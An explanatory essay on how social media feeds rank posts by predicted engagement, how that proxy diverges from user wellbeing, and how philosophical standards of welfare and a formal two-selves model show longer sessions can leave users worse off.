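# Engagement metrics as reward signals and their divergence from user wellbeing

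## How a feed turns behaviour into a reward

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, songs or products a particular person sees from a very large stock, and in what order. Amazon built the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted them in the 2010s, and they now fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. On most of these services, the order depends mainly on predicted engagement. Engagement is an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. It can rise whether the user is better or worse off, and nobody can tell which from the count alone.

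Companies want advertising revenue and contented users who come back, not only clicks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that these broader aims don't help companies choose which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody has a good way to measure what a single post contributes to them. Companies can, however, measure engagement with every post within seconds. Engagement also suits their business because, as another essay from the Institute points out, session length, engagement and return visits all measure the attention that a platform sells to advertisers.

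### Candidates, predictions and a score

The system builds a feed in three steps. It first gathers candidates, using a quick, rough method to cut millions of available posts down to a few hundred or a few thousand. It then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. Last, it combines the predictions for each post into a single ranking score and sorts the posts by that score. X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of its code, along with a description that follows this outline (X, 2026). One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, another searches the rest of the platform for posts that resemble the user's past interests, and a single model scores both sets. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walk-through of the August 2026 version, counts a few thousand candidates per request, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen.

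A model predicts how a user will respond to a post from records of how similar users responded to similar posts. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped. Even with this much data, individual predictions are poor. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much better in aggregate, good enough to make sorting posts by them worthwhile.

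A simple ranking score might be

score = w₁·P(click) + w₂·(expected watch time in seconds) + w₃·P(comment)

where P(click) is the predicted probability that this user clicks on this post, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are numbers that engineers choose. Take three invented posts, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.02, and let the weight on comments vary.

| Post | P(click) | Expected seconds | P(comment) | Score if w₃ = 5 | Score if w₃ = 10 | Score if w₃ = 20 |
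|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.10 | 5 | 0.040 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Cooking video | 0.20 | 30 | 0.005 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Angry political post | 0.15 | 12 | 0.060 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.59 |

With the user and the predictions unchanged, the ranking depends on w₃. The cooking video comes first when w₃ = 5, the political post overtakes it at 10, and at 20 the cooking video drops to last place, behind the holiday photo. A term with a negative weight can undo the effect. Suppose the user has a 1 in 100 chance of hiding the political post and a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding each of the other two. Adding −50·P(hide) to the score with w₃ = 10 then moves the political post from first place to last.

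Real scores have this form with many more terms. The "meaningful social interactions" score that Facebook introduced in 2018 was a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of likes, comments and other responses, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to release its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* At that time, its ranking used ten kinds of engagement. X's current model makes about sixty predictions for each post. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists its weights as of August 2026. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20, while a tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 and a report −234.

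These weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. X added a note to the code to say so. The trade site Social Media Today described some of the weights as points per action, and a false claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so their weight must be large for them to matter. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a chance of reporting it a thousand times smaller, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.005.

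X then adjusts the sum. It multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It also cuts the second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score and the third to about 44%, so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. The weights change over time, so a published formula may no longer describe the current feed. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from early December 2026, Mick, an X user who follows the releases, put the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72.

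### Six kinds of signal

Platforms can measure more than clicks and comments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of the alternatives. It draws on a day-long workshop with academics and staff from seven major platforms, and sorts the available measures into six groups.

| Signal | What it records | Examples |
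|---|---|---|
| Retention | A user's choice to come back to the platform | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality score | A rating of an item that is the same for every viewer | Spam score, toxicity score, informativeness score |
| Item-level survey | An answer to a question about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
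| User-level survey | An answer about the whole experience, or about the person's attitudes | Satisfaction with the platform, wellbeing |
| User control | A setting or button that changes what the user will see later | Follow, block, mute, "see less like this" |

Cunningham and colleagues class a like as engagement rather than a control, because other users can see it and it does not directly set what appears next. They count reporting a post as a control, even though a report may change nothing in the reporter's own feed. The signals also differ in who supplies them. A small fraction of users produces most of the engagement, and few people use the controls, but a platform can survey a random sample.

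All six can enter a ranking score if they can be expressed as a number for each post. The documentation for Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) lists predicted viewing time, likes and shares, as well as the chance that the user will click the "X" on a post or ask to see more like it. Five of the seven platforms in the workshop already used models to predict how people would answer item-level surveys. Retention and user-level surveys are harder to include because they describe a person over days or months and aren't tied to a particular post.

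### Four meanings of "the platform maximizes engagement"

A measure can also serve as a target at several levels of a company, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four.

| Level | Who or what uses it | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Executives, to judge a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout goal | Teams, to show what 6 to 12 months of changes achieved | Change in daily active users, impressions (items shown) or quality |
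| Launch test | Teams, to decide whether to release a feature after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Ranking score | The feed itself, to order posts at each visit | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

Someone who writes that a platform maximizes engagement could therefore mean that the feed sorts posts by predicted clicks, that a feature ships only if clicks rise in a two-week test, or that teams must show more impressions at the end of the year. Often they mean that the company wants more daily users, which is strictly a claim about retention. All of these claims can be true at once, or only one. A critic who has read the ranking formula and an executive thinking of the company's annual goals may therefore disagree in public about whether it maximizes engagement and both be right.

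The levels can also conflict. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking for clicks alone to ranking for a mixture of clicks and watch time. The company reported that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. A launch rule that required more clicks would have blocked the change.

### How platforms test a change

Holdout goals and launch tests both depend on randomized experiments. The platform randomly assigns users to the new ranking or the old one and compares the two groups' averages. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only in their feeds, apart from noise, so the difference in averages estimates the effect of the change.

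The noisier a metric is, the more users a test needs to detect a change in it. A test needs roughly 16/d² users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d standard deviations (SD), where the SD is the usual spread of a measure across people. That is 6,400 people per group for an effect of 0.05 SD and 160,000 for 0.01 SD. It is much easier to collect clicks than survey answers on that scale, and this alone tilts launch decisions towards engagement.

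The length of a test matters as much as its size, so platforms keep holdouts, random groups of users who stay on an old system for months or longer. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed without some of its quality terms, such as the penalties for clickbait and for pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active on most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than the holdout group's. In both cases, a test of the usual length for a launch would probably have shown the opposite of the long-term effect.

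Long holdouts also give the best evidence that engagement ranking raises use. Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the production ranking used many terms besides predicted engagement, so the 38% is not the effect of engagement prediction alone. They also caution that such experiments measure only effects on viewers. If a ranking rewards angry posts, authors may learn to write more of them, and both groups will see those posts, so comparing the groups does not show the harm.

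### In what sense the number is a reward

The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts step by step, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Applied to a feed, each step is an item shown, and the number depends on what the user does next. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) built the reward from three measurements: whether the user clicked, whether the user stayed and scrolled further, and how soon the user came back. Such a program usually maximizes a discounted sum

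r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An item that nobody clicks can still earn credit here, if people who see it return sooner.

The typical feed has no such learner at the top. Its models learn only to predict, and a correct forecast that nobody will click counts as a success. The pressure towards more engagement comes from sorting by the score and from the engineers who set the weights. They try a new set of weights, run a launch test, keep whichever version did better on the chosen launch measure, and start again. Over hundreds of rounds, this raises the measure much as a learning algorithm would, but more slowly and with people involved. A reward signal is whatever measured number a system is trained or tuned to increase, so in a hand-tuned feed the launch measure fits the definition better than the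 ranking score does.

Engineers would often prefer to tune for retention directly. But finding the weights that most improve retention takes many large, long experiments, and estimates from ordinary usage data are confounded by unrecorded differences between users. Training a model on retention is also hard because return visits are rare, come late, and are only partly due to any one recommendation, as *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) observes. Engineers therefore usually use engagement as a proxy for retention.

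### Reward, inferred preference and welfare

Suppose someone stops to watch footage of a car crash for 90 seconds. The reward is 90 seconds of watch time. The system in effect infers that the person wants crash footage and shows more of it. The reward, the person's preference and their welfare are three different quantities. The system can go wrong by inferring a preference the person doesn't have, or by satisfying a real preference in a way that doesn't make their life go better.

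Inferring preference from reward assumes revealed preference, the idea that what people choose shows what they want. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), engagement-based ranking makes this assumption when it treats engagement with an item as a sign that the user wanted to see it. Some errors at this step are mundane, and more data and better statistics can reduce them. For example, people pay more attention to whatever is at the top of the screen, so a click partly reflects an item's position. A like on a photograph of a celebrity at the Grammys could be for the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

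They help much less with inferring welfare from preference. A person can want the next video, watch it to the end and then wish they had gone to bed, and a system that perfectly predicted what they would watch would still put that video first. The 2019 reinforcement learning paper makes this inference quickly, arguing that satisfied users come back more often, so the time between visits can reflect satisfaction. It can, but people also come back out of habit. The size of the gap between preference and welfare depends on how welfare is defined, since judging it by pleasure in the moment, by how someone remembers the evening or by what habits they want on reflection may lead to different conclusions.

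Engineers sometimes act on a guess about welfare anyway, as with the closeness adjustment in Facebook's 2018 score. A model that predicts engagement well should already have learned which users respond to their friends, so the adjustment was redundant if the goal was engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that Facebook added it by hand to favour friends and family, accepting some loss of short-term engagement in the hope of long-term satisfaction that the algorithm could not measure.

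## Deciding what counts as good for the user

Facebook's engineers gave extra weight to posts from friends and family, betting that this would make users better off. Nobody can tell whether it did without first deciding what "better off" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that philosophers use "well-being", or "welfare", to mean what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or good for others. In this sense, a feed that coarsens a country's politics may still be good for its users.

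There are four plausible standards for when a user is better off. She gets what she chooses, her time feels good as she spends it, she later looks back on it as good, or it fits what she wants after thinking it over. These standards may coincide. When they don't, a designer who hasn't picked one will probably end up using the first, because it is the easiest to measure.

### What choices show

Ranking by engagement relies on the assumption of revealed preference. Economists who use this assumption assign each outcome a decision utility, which is the weight it carries in a person's choices. If someone reliably picks a cooking video over a news clip, the cooking video has the higher decision utility for her, whatever her reasons.

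Judging what is good for users by what they choose is appealing partly because anyone can observe a choice, while pleasure and pain are inside people's heads. A user also knows things about her evening that no platform will ever learn, such as that she is waiting for a phone call, or that her late father used to cook a certain dish. And she may want things other than pleasant feelings. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that it was an illusion. He thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because people want to write the novel, not only to feel as if they had. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) argues that "happiness" is so ambiguous, and the objections to equating it with welfare so serious, that economists would do better to keep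 measuring welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied.

Choice data can also produce useful estimates. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment on consumer surplus, the value people get from a choice beyond what it costs them. Personalized rankings produced substantially more surplus than a list of bestsellers, although the gains were uneven.

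However, Hausman is defending preferences, while a feed records behaviour. Someone who believes it is good for people to get what they want can still doubt that a user who watched 90 seconds of crash footage wanted to see it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

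Economists replied to this sort of worry by arguing that rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them, so their choices provide all the information anyone needs. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, answer with the example of a man with profound amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, and an economist who saw only his choices could not tell that one of them hurts him.

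People with normal memories also misjudge what they will enjoy. Kahneman and colleagues describe two experiments in which people repeatedly ate ice cream or yogurt, or listened to music, for a week, and could not predict how their liking for it would change. A choice based on a bad forecast is weak evidence of how the experience will turn out.

### Adding up the moments

Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels, which is close to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. Kahneman and colleagues build it up from instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment. They compare instant utility to felt temperature. People can report how hot or cold they feel, and they easily recognize a neutral point between the two. Pleasure and distress also have a neutral point between them, which can serve as zero.

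To judge an evening, someone has to combine its moments into one number, which Kahneman and colleagues call total utility. They propose three conditions for doing so:

1. Adding a stretch of neutral time to an experience leaves its total unchanged.
2. Making any moment better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

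They then prove that, given some technical assumptions, these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never falls as u rises and equals zero at the neutral point. The function is there because a rating of 6 need not be twice as good as a rating of 3. If the ratings are good enough for differences between them to be meaningful, v drops out, and total utility is the area under the curve of how the person felt.

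The formula weights every minute equally, whenever it comes, whereas reinforcement learning systems usually discount later rewards. Kahneman and colleagues point out that discounting creates a bias towards actions with immediate benefits and long-term costs, which include many self-destructive habits. The formula also assigns utility to moments, not items. The tenth comedy clip in a feed may feel flat to someone who loved the first, and a score that adds up a separate prediction for each clip would not capture this.

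Dolan and Kahneman argue in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* that asking people what they would prefer is unlikely to give meaningful data on what it is like to live through different experiences. Economists had long used this method to value illnesses for health policy.

*Back to Bentham?* limits its analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". Kahneman and colleagues say that this covers some human outcomes but not others, and they do not claim that pleasure is all that matters in life.

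That judgment is hard to make with confidence about a feed. The ratings would have to capture everything the person feels, and someone asked about her evening online may leave out the dread of tomorrow's exam that she felt throughout. The ratings would also have to cover a period long enough to include the consequences. Watching pleasant videos late at night can spoil the next morning, and a conversation that starts in the comments can turn into a friendship. A longer period catches more of these effects, but there is no obvious place to stop short of a whole life. A randomized test eases both problems a little. If researchers ask people in both groups how they feel at random moments of the day, whether or not the app is open, the difference between the groups includes at least the short-term spillovers.

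### What people remember

Remembered utility is a person's overall judgment of an experience after it has ended. It would be a cheap substitute for total utility if people remembered by adding up moments, but they don't. According to the peak-end rule, they come close to averaging two moments, the most intense one and the last:

remembered utility ≈ (peak + end) / 2

Fredrickson and Kahneman tested this in 1993 by showing people sixteen plotless film clips. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip came in a version of about 45 seconds and one of about 120 seconds, and each viewer saw the long version of half the clips and the short version of the rest. Viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, and afterwards rated how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall. The average of the peak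 and final moment-to-moment ratings correlated with the overall ratings at 0.77 for the pleasant films and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. After accounting for peak and end, the researchers found that the length of the film made almost no difference (correlations of 0.06 and −0.02).

A study of colonoscopies, which were often painful at the time, found the same pattern outside the laboratory. Patients at a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. The average of peak and end discomfort correlated 0.67 with that later rating. Duration correlated only 0.03, although the procedures varied widely in length (mean 23 minutes, SD 13). For 53 patients, an observer made the minute-by-minute ratings instead, and these predicted the patients' later judgments about as well (0.71). This is some evidence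 that one person can measure another's feelings.

Adding pain to an experience can improve people's memory of it, as we would expect if they ignore duration. In one experiment, people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 whose pain had clearly eased towards the end. Yet people who compare descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always choose the short one. In a later study of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the colonoscope in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half, and those patients remembered the procedure as less bad.

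Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 results from this literature in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*. The average of an experience's peak and end had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later judgments of it, and duration had almost no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted those judgments about as well. So there is strong evidence that people neglect duration, but weaker evidence that they rely on the peak and end in particular rather than on a general impression of how good the experience was.

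There is a case for using memory as the standard even though these findings suggest that it measures experience poorly. People keep little of an experience except the memory, and they use it to decide what to do next. Class notes from Pomona College give the example of running a marathon or swimming to exhaustion, which feels lousy at the time, but people call it a good workout afterward and come back the next day. Kahneman himself later came to doubt that experience alone determines well-being. He came to think that people setting long-term goals want a life they can look back on with satisfaction, and he found it awkward to hold a theory of well-being that did not match what people wanted for themselves.

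Still, duration neglect is hard to defend in judging something a person does for hours every day. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that some addicts do not regret their addiction partly because they remember the brief, intense pleasures and give little weight to the long stretches of mild misery in between.

### Two sessions, three verdicts

A hypothetical user could spend an evening in either of two ways. Her enjoyment is scored relative to whatever else she would do with the time, which counts as zero. In session A, she watches videos for 20 minutes at a steady +3 and closes the app. In session B, she watches the same 20 minutes, then scrolls for an hour at −1, slightly bored, until a last video brings her back to +3 for 5 minutes.

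| Measure | Session A | Session B | Better session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time (minutes) | 20 | 85 | B |
| Total utility (minutes × rating, summed) | 60 | 60 − 60 + 15 = 15 | A |
| Remembered utility, by the peak-end rule | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Remembered utility, by the plain average | 3 | 0.18 | A |

A system that treats watch time as welfare would steer her towards B, although A gives her four times the total utility. This result does not depend much on the exact ratings. Compared with A, B has 60 more mildly unpleasant minutes and 5 more pleasant ones, so B is better for her only if one pleasant minute outweighs 12 unpleasant ones.

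The choice of zero matters more. Suppose zero means a neutral mood instead, and when she closes the app she lies awake worrying at −2. Session A is then followed by 65 bad minutes, and the evening totals 60 − 130 = −70, much worse than B's 15. If she phones a friend at +1 after session A instead, the evening totals 125. A feed's effect on someone depends on what it displaces, and the platform usually can't observe what that is. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* builds this comparison into its criterion of regret, the loss a person feels when the option she chose turns out worse than one she passed up.

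The verdict based on memory is the least certain of the three. The peak-end rule ignores the dull hour, while a plain average puts B barely above zero. Kahneman and colleagues note that none of the episodes in their experiments mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments, and most sessions on a feed surely do, so nobody should be confident about how she will remember B. If the peak-end rule does hold, a team that tuned a feed for remembered utility alone could succeed by saving something good for the end. Without its last video, session B has a total utility of 0 and a remembered utility of 1. The video raises the total by only 15 but raises the remembered utility to 3. If the dull stretch lasted two hours instead of one, the total would fall to −45, but the remembered utility would stay at 3.

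### What people want on reflection

None of these numbers depends on what the user thinks of the dull hour. She may wish she usually closed the app after 20 minutes. That wish is a reflective preference, which is what a person wants after thinking it over, including the habits she wants to have.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its best-known form in 1971. An addict who craves a drug has a first-order desire to take it. If he also wants not to act on that desire, he has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, a preference about which of his desires should move him to act. According to class notes from Pomona College, such an unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

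The usual argument for giving reflection this role uses Derek Parfit's example of another drug, which gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning, and severe suffering in anyone who goes without. Because the supply is free and will never run out, someone who takes the drug will satisfy a powerful desire every day for life. If welfare consisted in satisfying as many desires as possible, becoming addicted would be very good for them. A feed can accumulate satisfied desires in much the same way, because each video may create a small desire to see the next one, which the feed then satisfies.

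Anyone who thinks welfare is getting what you want has to say which wants count. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) sets out three ways to choose. One is to count what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. Another is to give priority to higher-order desires, like those of Frankfurt's addict. The third is to count "global" desires, which concern a whole life or a large part of it, such as the desire not to be an addict.

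The *Well-Being* entry describes an orphan raised in a monastery who is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what the other lives would be like. He is choosing for his life as a whole, but he may still be choosing badly. Counting only informed desires handles his case, but not that of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. On the usual version of the informed-desire theory, giving someone a thing she would want if she were better informed does her no good until she actually wants it. A feed full of lectures that a user would appreciate if she knew more about physics therefore does not yet serve her.

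It is not obvious why the reflective self should have authority over the impulsive one. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of the long-run, thoughtful self as the person's actual preferences, and they acknowledge that this is a perspective they adopt. The standard objection is that this kind of view leads to a regress. If a first-order desire has authority only when the person approves of it through a second-order desire, then the second-order desire would seem to need approval through a third, since it is also a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first replied that a person can stop the regress by making a decisive commitment, and later that it is enough for her to be satisfied with what moves her, without restlessness or resistance.

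The origin of a reflective preference can also count against it. On accounts like Frankfurt's, how someone acquired her higher-order attitudes doesn't matter. Critics object that a person whose upbringing left her unable to question her own attitudes is really controlled by whoever indoctrinated her, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains. A feed could have a milder effect of this kind if years of fitness videos gave a user the ideals by which she now judges how she spends her evenings.

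People's considered answers about what is good for them can also be wrong. A nurse may tell a researcher that she wants more documentaries, then watch sketch comedy after every twelve-hour shift. She may lack willpower, but it is just as likely that she needs the comedy and named documentaries because they sound better.

Reflection seems most trustworthy when it draws on information that impulse leaves out. At midnight a user is deciding whether to watch one more video, while on Sunday she can consider the whole week, including the mornings after late nights. This is a good reason to trust her Sunday judgment about how much time to spend and what kinds of videos to watch, especially if she has tried changing her habits and still prefers the change. It is much less reason to trust her predictions about which individual videos will be worth watching.

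Many people have no view about most of what they scroll past. In Frankfurt's terms they are wantons about it, and he did not count wantons as persons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as a bit stipulative, since an adult without second-order volitions would surely still be a person. Users without such a view can still have a good or bad evening, so a designer who relies on reflective preference needs another standard to judge it.

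### Content that feels bad, and people who adapt

Some of the most valuable things on a feed are unpleasant to watch or read. Footage from a war, news of a friend's illness and a hard lecture on statistics may all have negative instant utility, so a feed that maximized instant utility would hide them.

Measuring feelings over a longer period accounts for some of these cases. The lecture may help in an exam, and the news of the illness may lead to a visit that both friends are glad of. It doesn't obviously account for the war footage, which may leave a viewer sadder for a week and no happier later. If she is still right to want to see it, something other than her feelings must make it good for her. It may satisfy her reflective preference to know what is happening, or knowledge may be good for people in itself. Philosophers call the second kind of view an objective list theory, because it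 includes a list of goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people whether or not they enjoy them. A designer who boosts friends' posts because they think friendship is good for people is relying on such a list. Critics commonly call this elitist, and one response is to count an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

The Pomona College notes on the marathon distinguish between pain that is part of the point to overcome, as it is for a runner, and pain that is incidental to the goal, as in childbirth. Experienced utility comes closer to the truth when the pain is incidental. On a feed, the effort of following a statistics lecture is like the runner's pain, while irritation at the insults posted below it is incidental. Only incidental bad feelings are a clear reason to rank something lower.

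Adaptation, the tendency for feelings to drift back after circumstances change, is a problem for more than one standard of what is good for a user. It makes people's choices a less reliable guide, because they fail to foresee it. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, explains that people often judge a lasting state by imagining the moment of entering it. They also tend to give too much weight to whatever is new, which he calls a focusing illusion. Most people are therefore surprised to learn that lottery winners are not particularly happy. A user who expects a large following to transform her life may be making the same mistake.

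Experienced utility avoids that mistake but has the reverse problem. Someone whose friends have gradually drifted away as his screen time grew may now feel fine, so his moment-by-moment ratings would show no loss. If he would still want his friends back on reflection, a question about his life as a whole could reveal the loss that those ratings missed.

### The charge of paternalism

When a designer departs from what users choose, someone will object that engineers should not decide what is good for adults. Kahneman and colleagues take this objection seriously but think its defenders often give the wrong reason for it. They consider the argument that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them weak if people will choose 90 seconds of pain over 60. They think the value of freedom and the risk that those with coercive power will abuse it are better reasons. The *Well-Being*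 entry makes a related point, that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself permit anyone to impose it. Someone can hold very demanding views about the good life and still believe that neither the state nor a company should ever interfere with how people live.

A feed has to put something first, so its designer influences users even without a theory of what is good for them. Ranking by engagement doesn't simply defer to users either. If a user says she wants fewer videos about dieting, but the system keeps showing them because she keeps watching, it gives an inference from her behaviour more weight than what she said she wanted.

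The stakes are lower when a ranking forbids nothing, since the user can always scroll further or search, but the worry remains. The designer may be mistaken about the user's interests, and has a commercial incentive to err in the company's favor. A feed can also bypass the user's judgment while leaving all her options open, if it is arranged so that she never has to think about them. And if the feed always winds down for her after 20 minutes, she may get no practice at stopping.

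The objection's strength depends on the standard. It is strongest against a designer who optimizes experienced utility and hides war footage from someone who has good reasons for wanting to see it. It is weakest when the user has asked for the change herself, as the party guest might ask the host to take away the chips, and can reverse it whenever she likes. The awkward case in between is a model that infers from other people's answers what a user would want on reflection, because she has not asked for anything and may disagree.

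### What the designer has to write down

No formula combines the four standards, so the designer must decide which has priority for the product and state that choice. The designer should also specify the period over which the standard applies, the alternative against which time on the feed is compared, and which standard gives way when two conflict. Without a rule for conflicts, a team can always choose a standard by which its latest launch benefited users.

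For a general-purpose feed, there is a good case for prioritizing reflective preference on how much time people spend and on what kinds of content, because it is most reliable on those questions. Experienced utility can serve as a check, and as the main standard where users have no considered view. Once someone has decided to watch cooking videos, her choices remain the best evidence of which ones she would like. Experienced utility could reasonably come first in an app for calming people before sleep, but not in a news app.

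A team that agreed might write: "Our feed serves a user well if, looking back over a month, she would choose to spend about the same time here on about the same things, given what else she could have done. If her mood worsens during that time, we investigate, even if she says she is content. We do not count extra watch time as a benefit in itself." Under this statement, session B is a failure if she would rather have had the hour back, even though she watched more than four times as long. Another team could defend a different statement.

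## Working out when more engagement means less welfare

Even with such a statement, a team can't tell from its logs whether a change that made sessions longer was good for users. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when such changes help users. In the model, the company wants only to make its users happy, but it mistakenly treats time spent as evidence of happiness. Advertising revenue gives real companies another reason to lengthen sessions, but the mistake would remain without it.

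### Two selves and four numbers

In the model, a user looks at posts one after another, and two selves share control over when she stops. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post. If the post appeals to it, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue, taking into account what is likely to follow. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and Kleinberg and colleagues judge her welfare entirely from its point of view.

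Four numbers describe the feed and the user:

- **p**, moreishness, is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self, so that she automatically sees another.
- **q**, span, is the probability after each post that the reflective self is still interested in seeing more.
- **v**, value, is the average benefit of a post to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- **W**, the outside option, is the benefit she would get from spending the same time on something else.

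A session has two phases. During the first, she is still getting something out of the feed. She sees one post for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−q) posts on average. Each is worth v − W to her. The second phase begins once the reflective self has had enough. With probability p the last post has caught the impulsive self and she sees one more, with probability p² she sees at least two more, and the sum this time is p/(1−p). These posts do nothing for the reflective self and cost W each. Adding the two phases gives

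T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

where T is the expected length of a session in posts and S is its expected utility, net of what she gave up. If S would be negative, she doesn't visit, and both are zero.

If W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, she wants about ten posts, and each is worth 1 more to her than the alternative. The table shows what happens as the feed becomes more moreish, first with v fixed at 2 and then with v rising slightly with p.

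| Moreishness p | Session length T if she visits | Utility S if v = 2 | Utility S if v = 2 + 0.4p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.92 | 21.5 | No visit | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 29 | No visit | No visit |

### Rising engagement, then nothing

With v fixed, every post that moreishness adds to the session reduces her net benefit by exactly 1. By p = 0.9, her sessions are almost twice as long as at the start, and nearly all of the benefit is gone. At p = 10/11, or about 0.91, she sees 20 posts and her net benefit is zero. If p rises any further, she quits. The company would have seen a series of successful launches and then a collapse, with no warning in the session lengths.

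Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes session length always leaves the user with a utility of zero. They connect this result with people who go "cold turkey" and announce that they are deleting their accounts, often after being among the heaviest users. They offer this as an everyday observation, without data, so the model explains sudden quitting but doesn't show how common it is.

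Users differ in what else they could be doing, so in a large population visits fall gradually as p rises instead of stopping all at once. Suppose that W varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across users, with v still fixed at 2. About 93% of users visit at p = 0.8, about 55% at 0.9, and only 19% at 0.95. Over the same range, the average session among those who still visit grows from 14 posts to 19 and then 29. A team that tracked only this average would think the product was improving while users were leaving.

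Counting posts viewed across everyone who used to visit would reveal the loss but wouldn't fully protect users. In this example, the total is highest at p ≈ 0.77, just before anyone leaves, when the average user's utility has already fallen from 10 to 6.7.

### Chips and salad

Designers should not necessarily get rid of moreishness, since a documentary may hold the impulsive self because it is good. In the last column of the table, value therefore rises with moreishness. Her utility now increases at first, peaks at 11 when p = 0.5, and stays above its starting level until p = 0.75. Engagement keeps rising until about p = 0.93, where it peaks at about 24 posts a session and her utility is zero.

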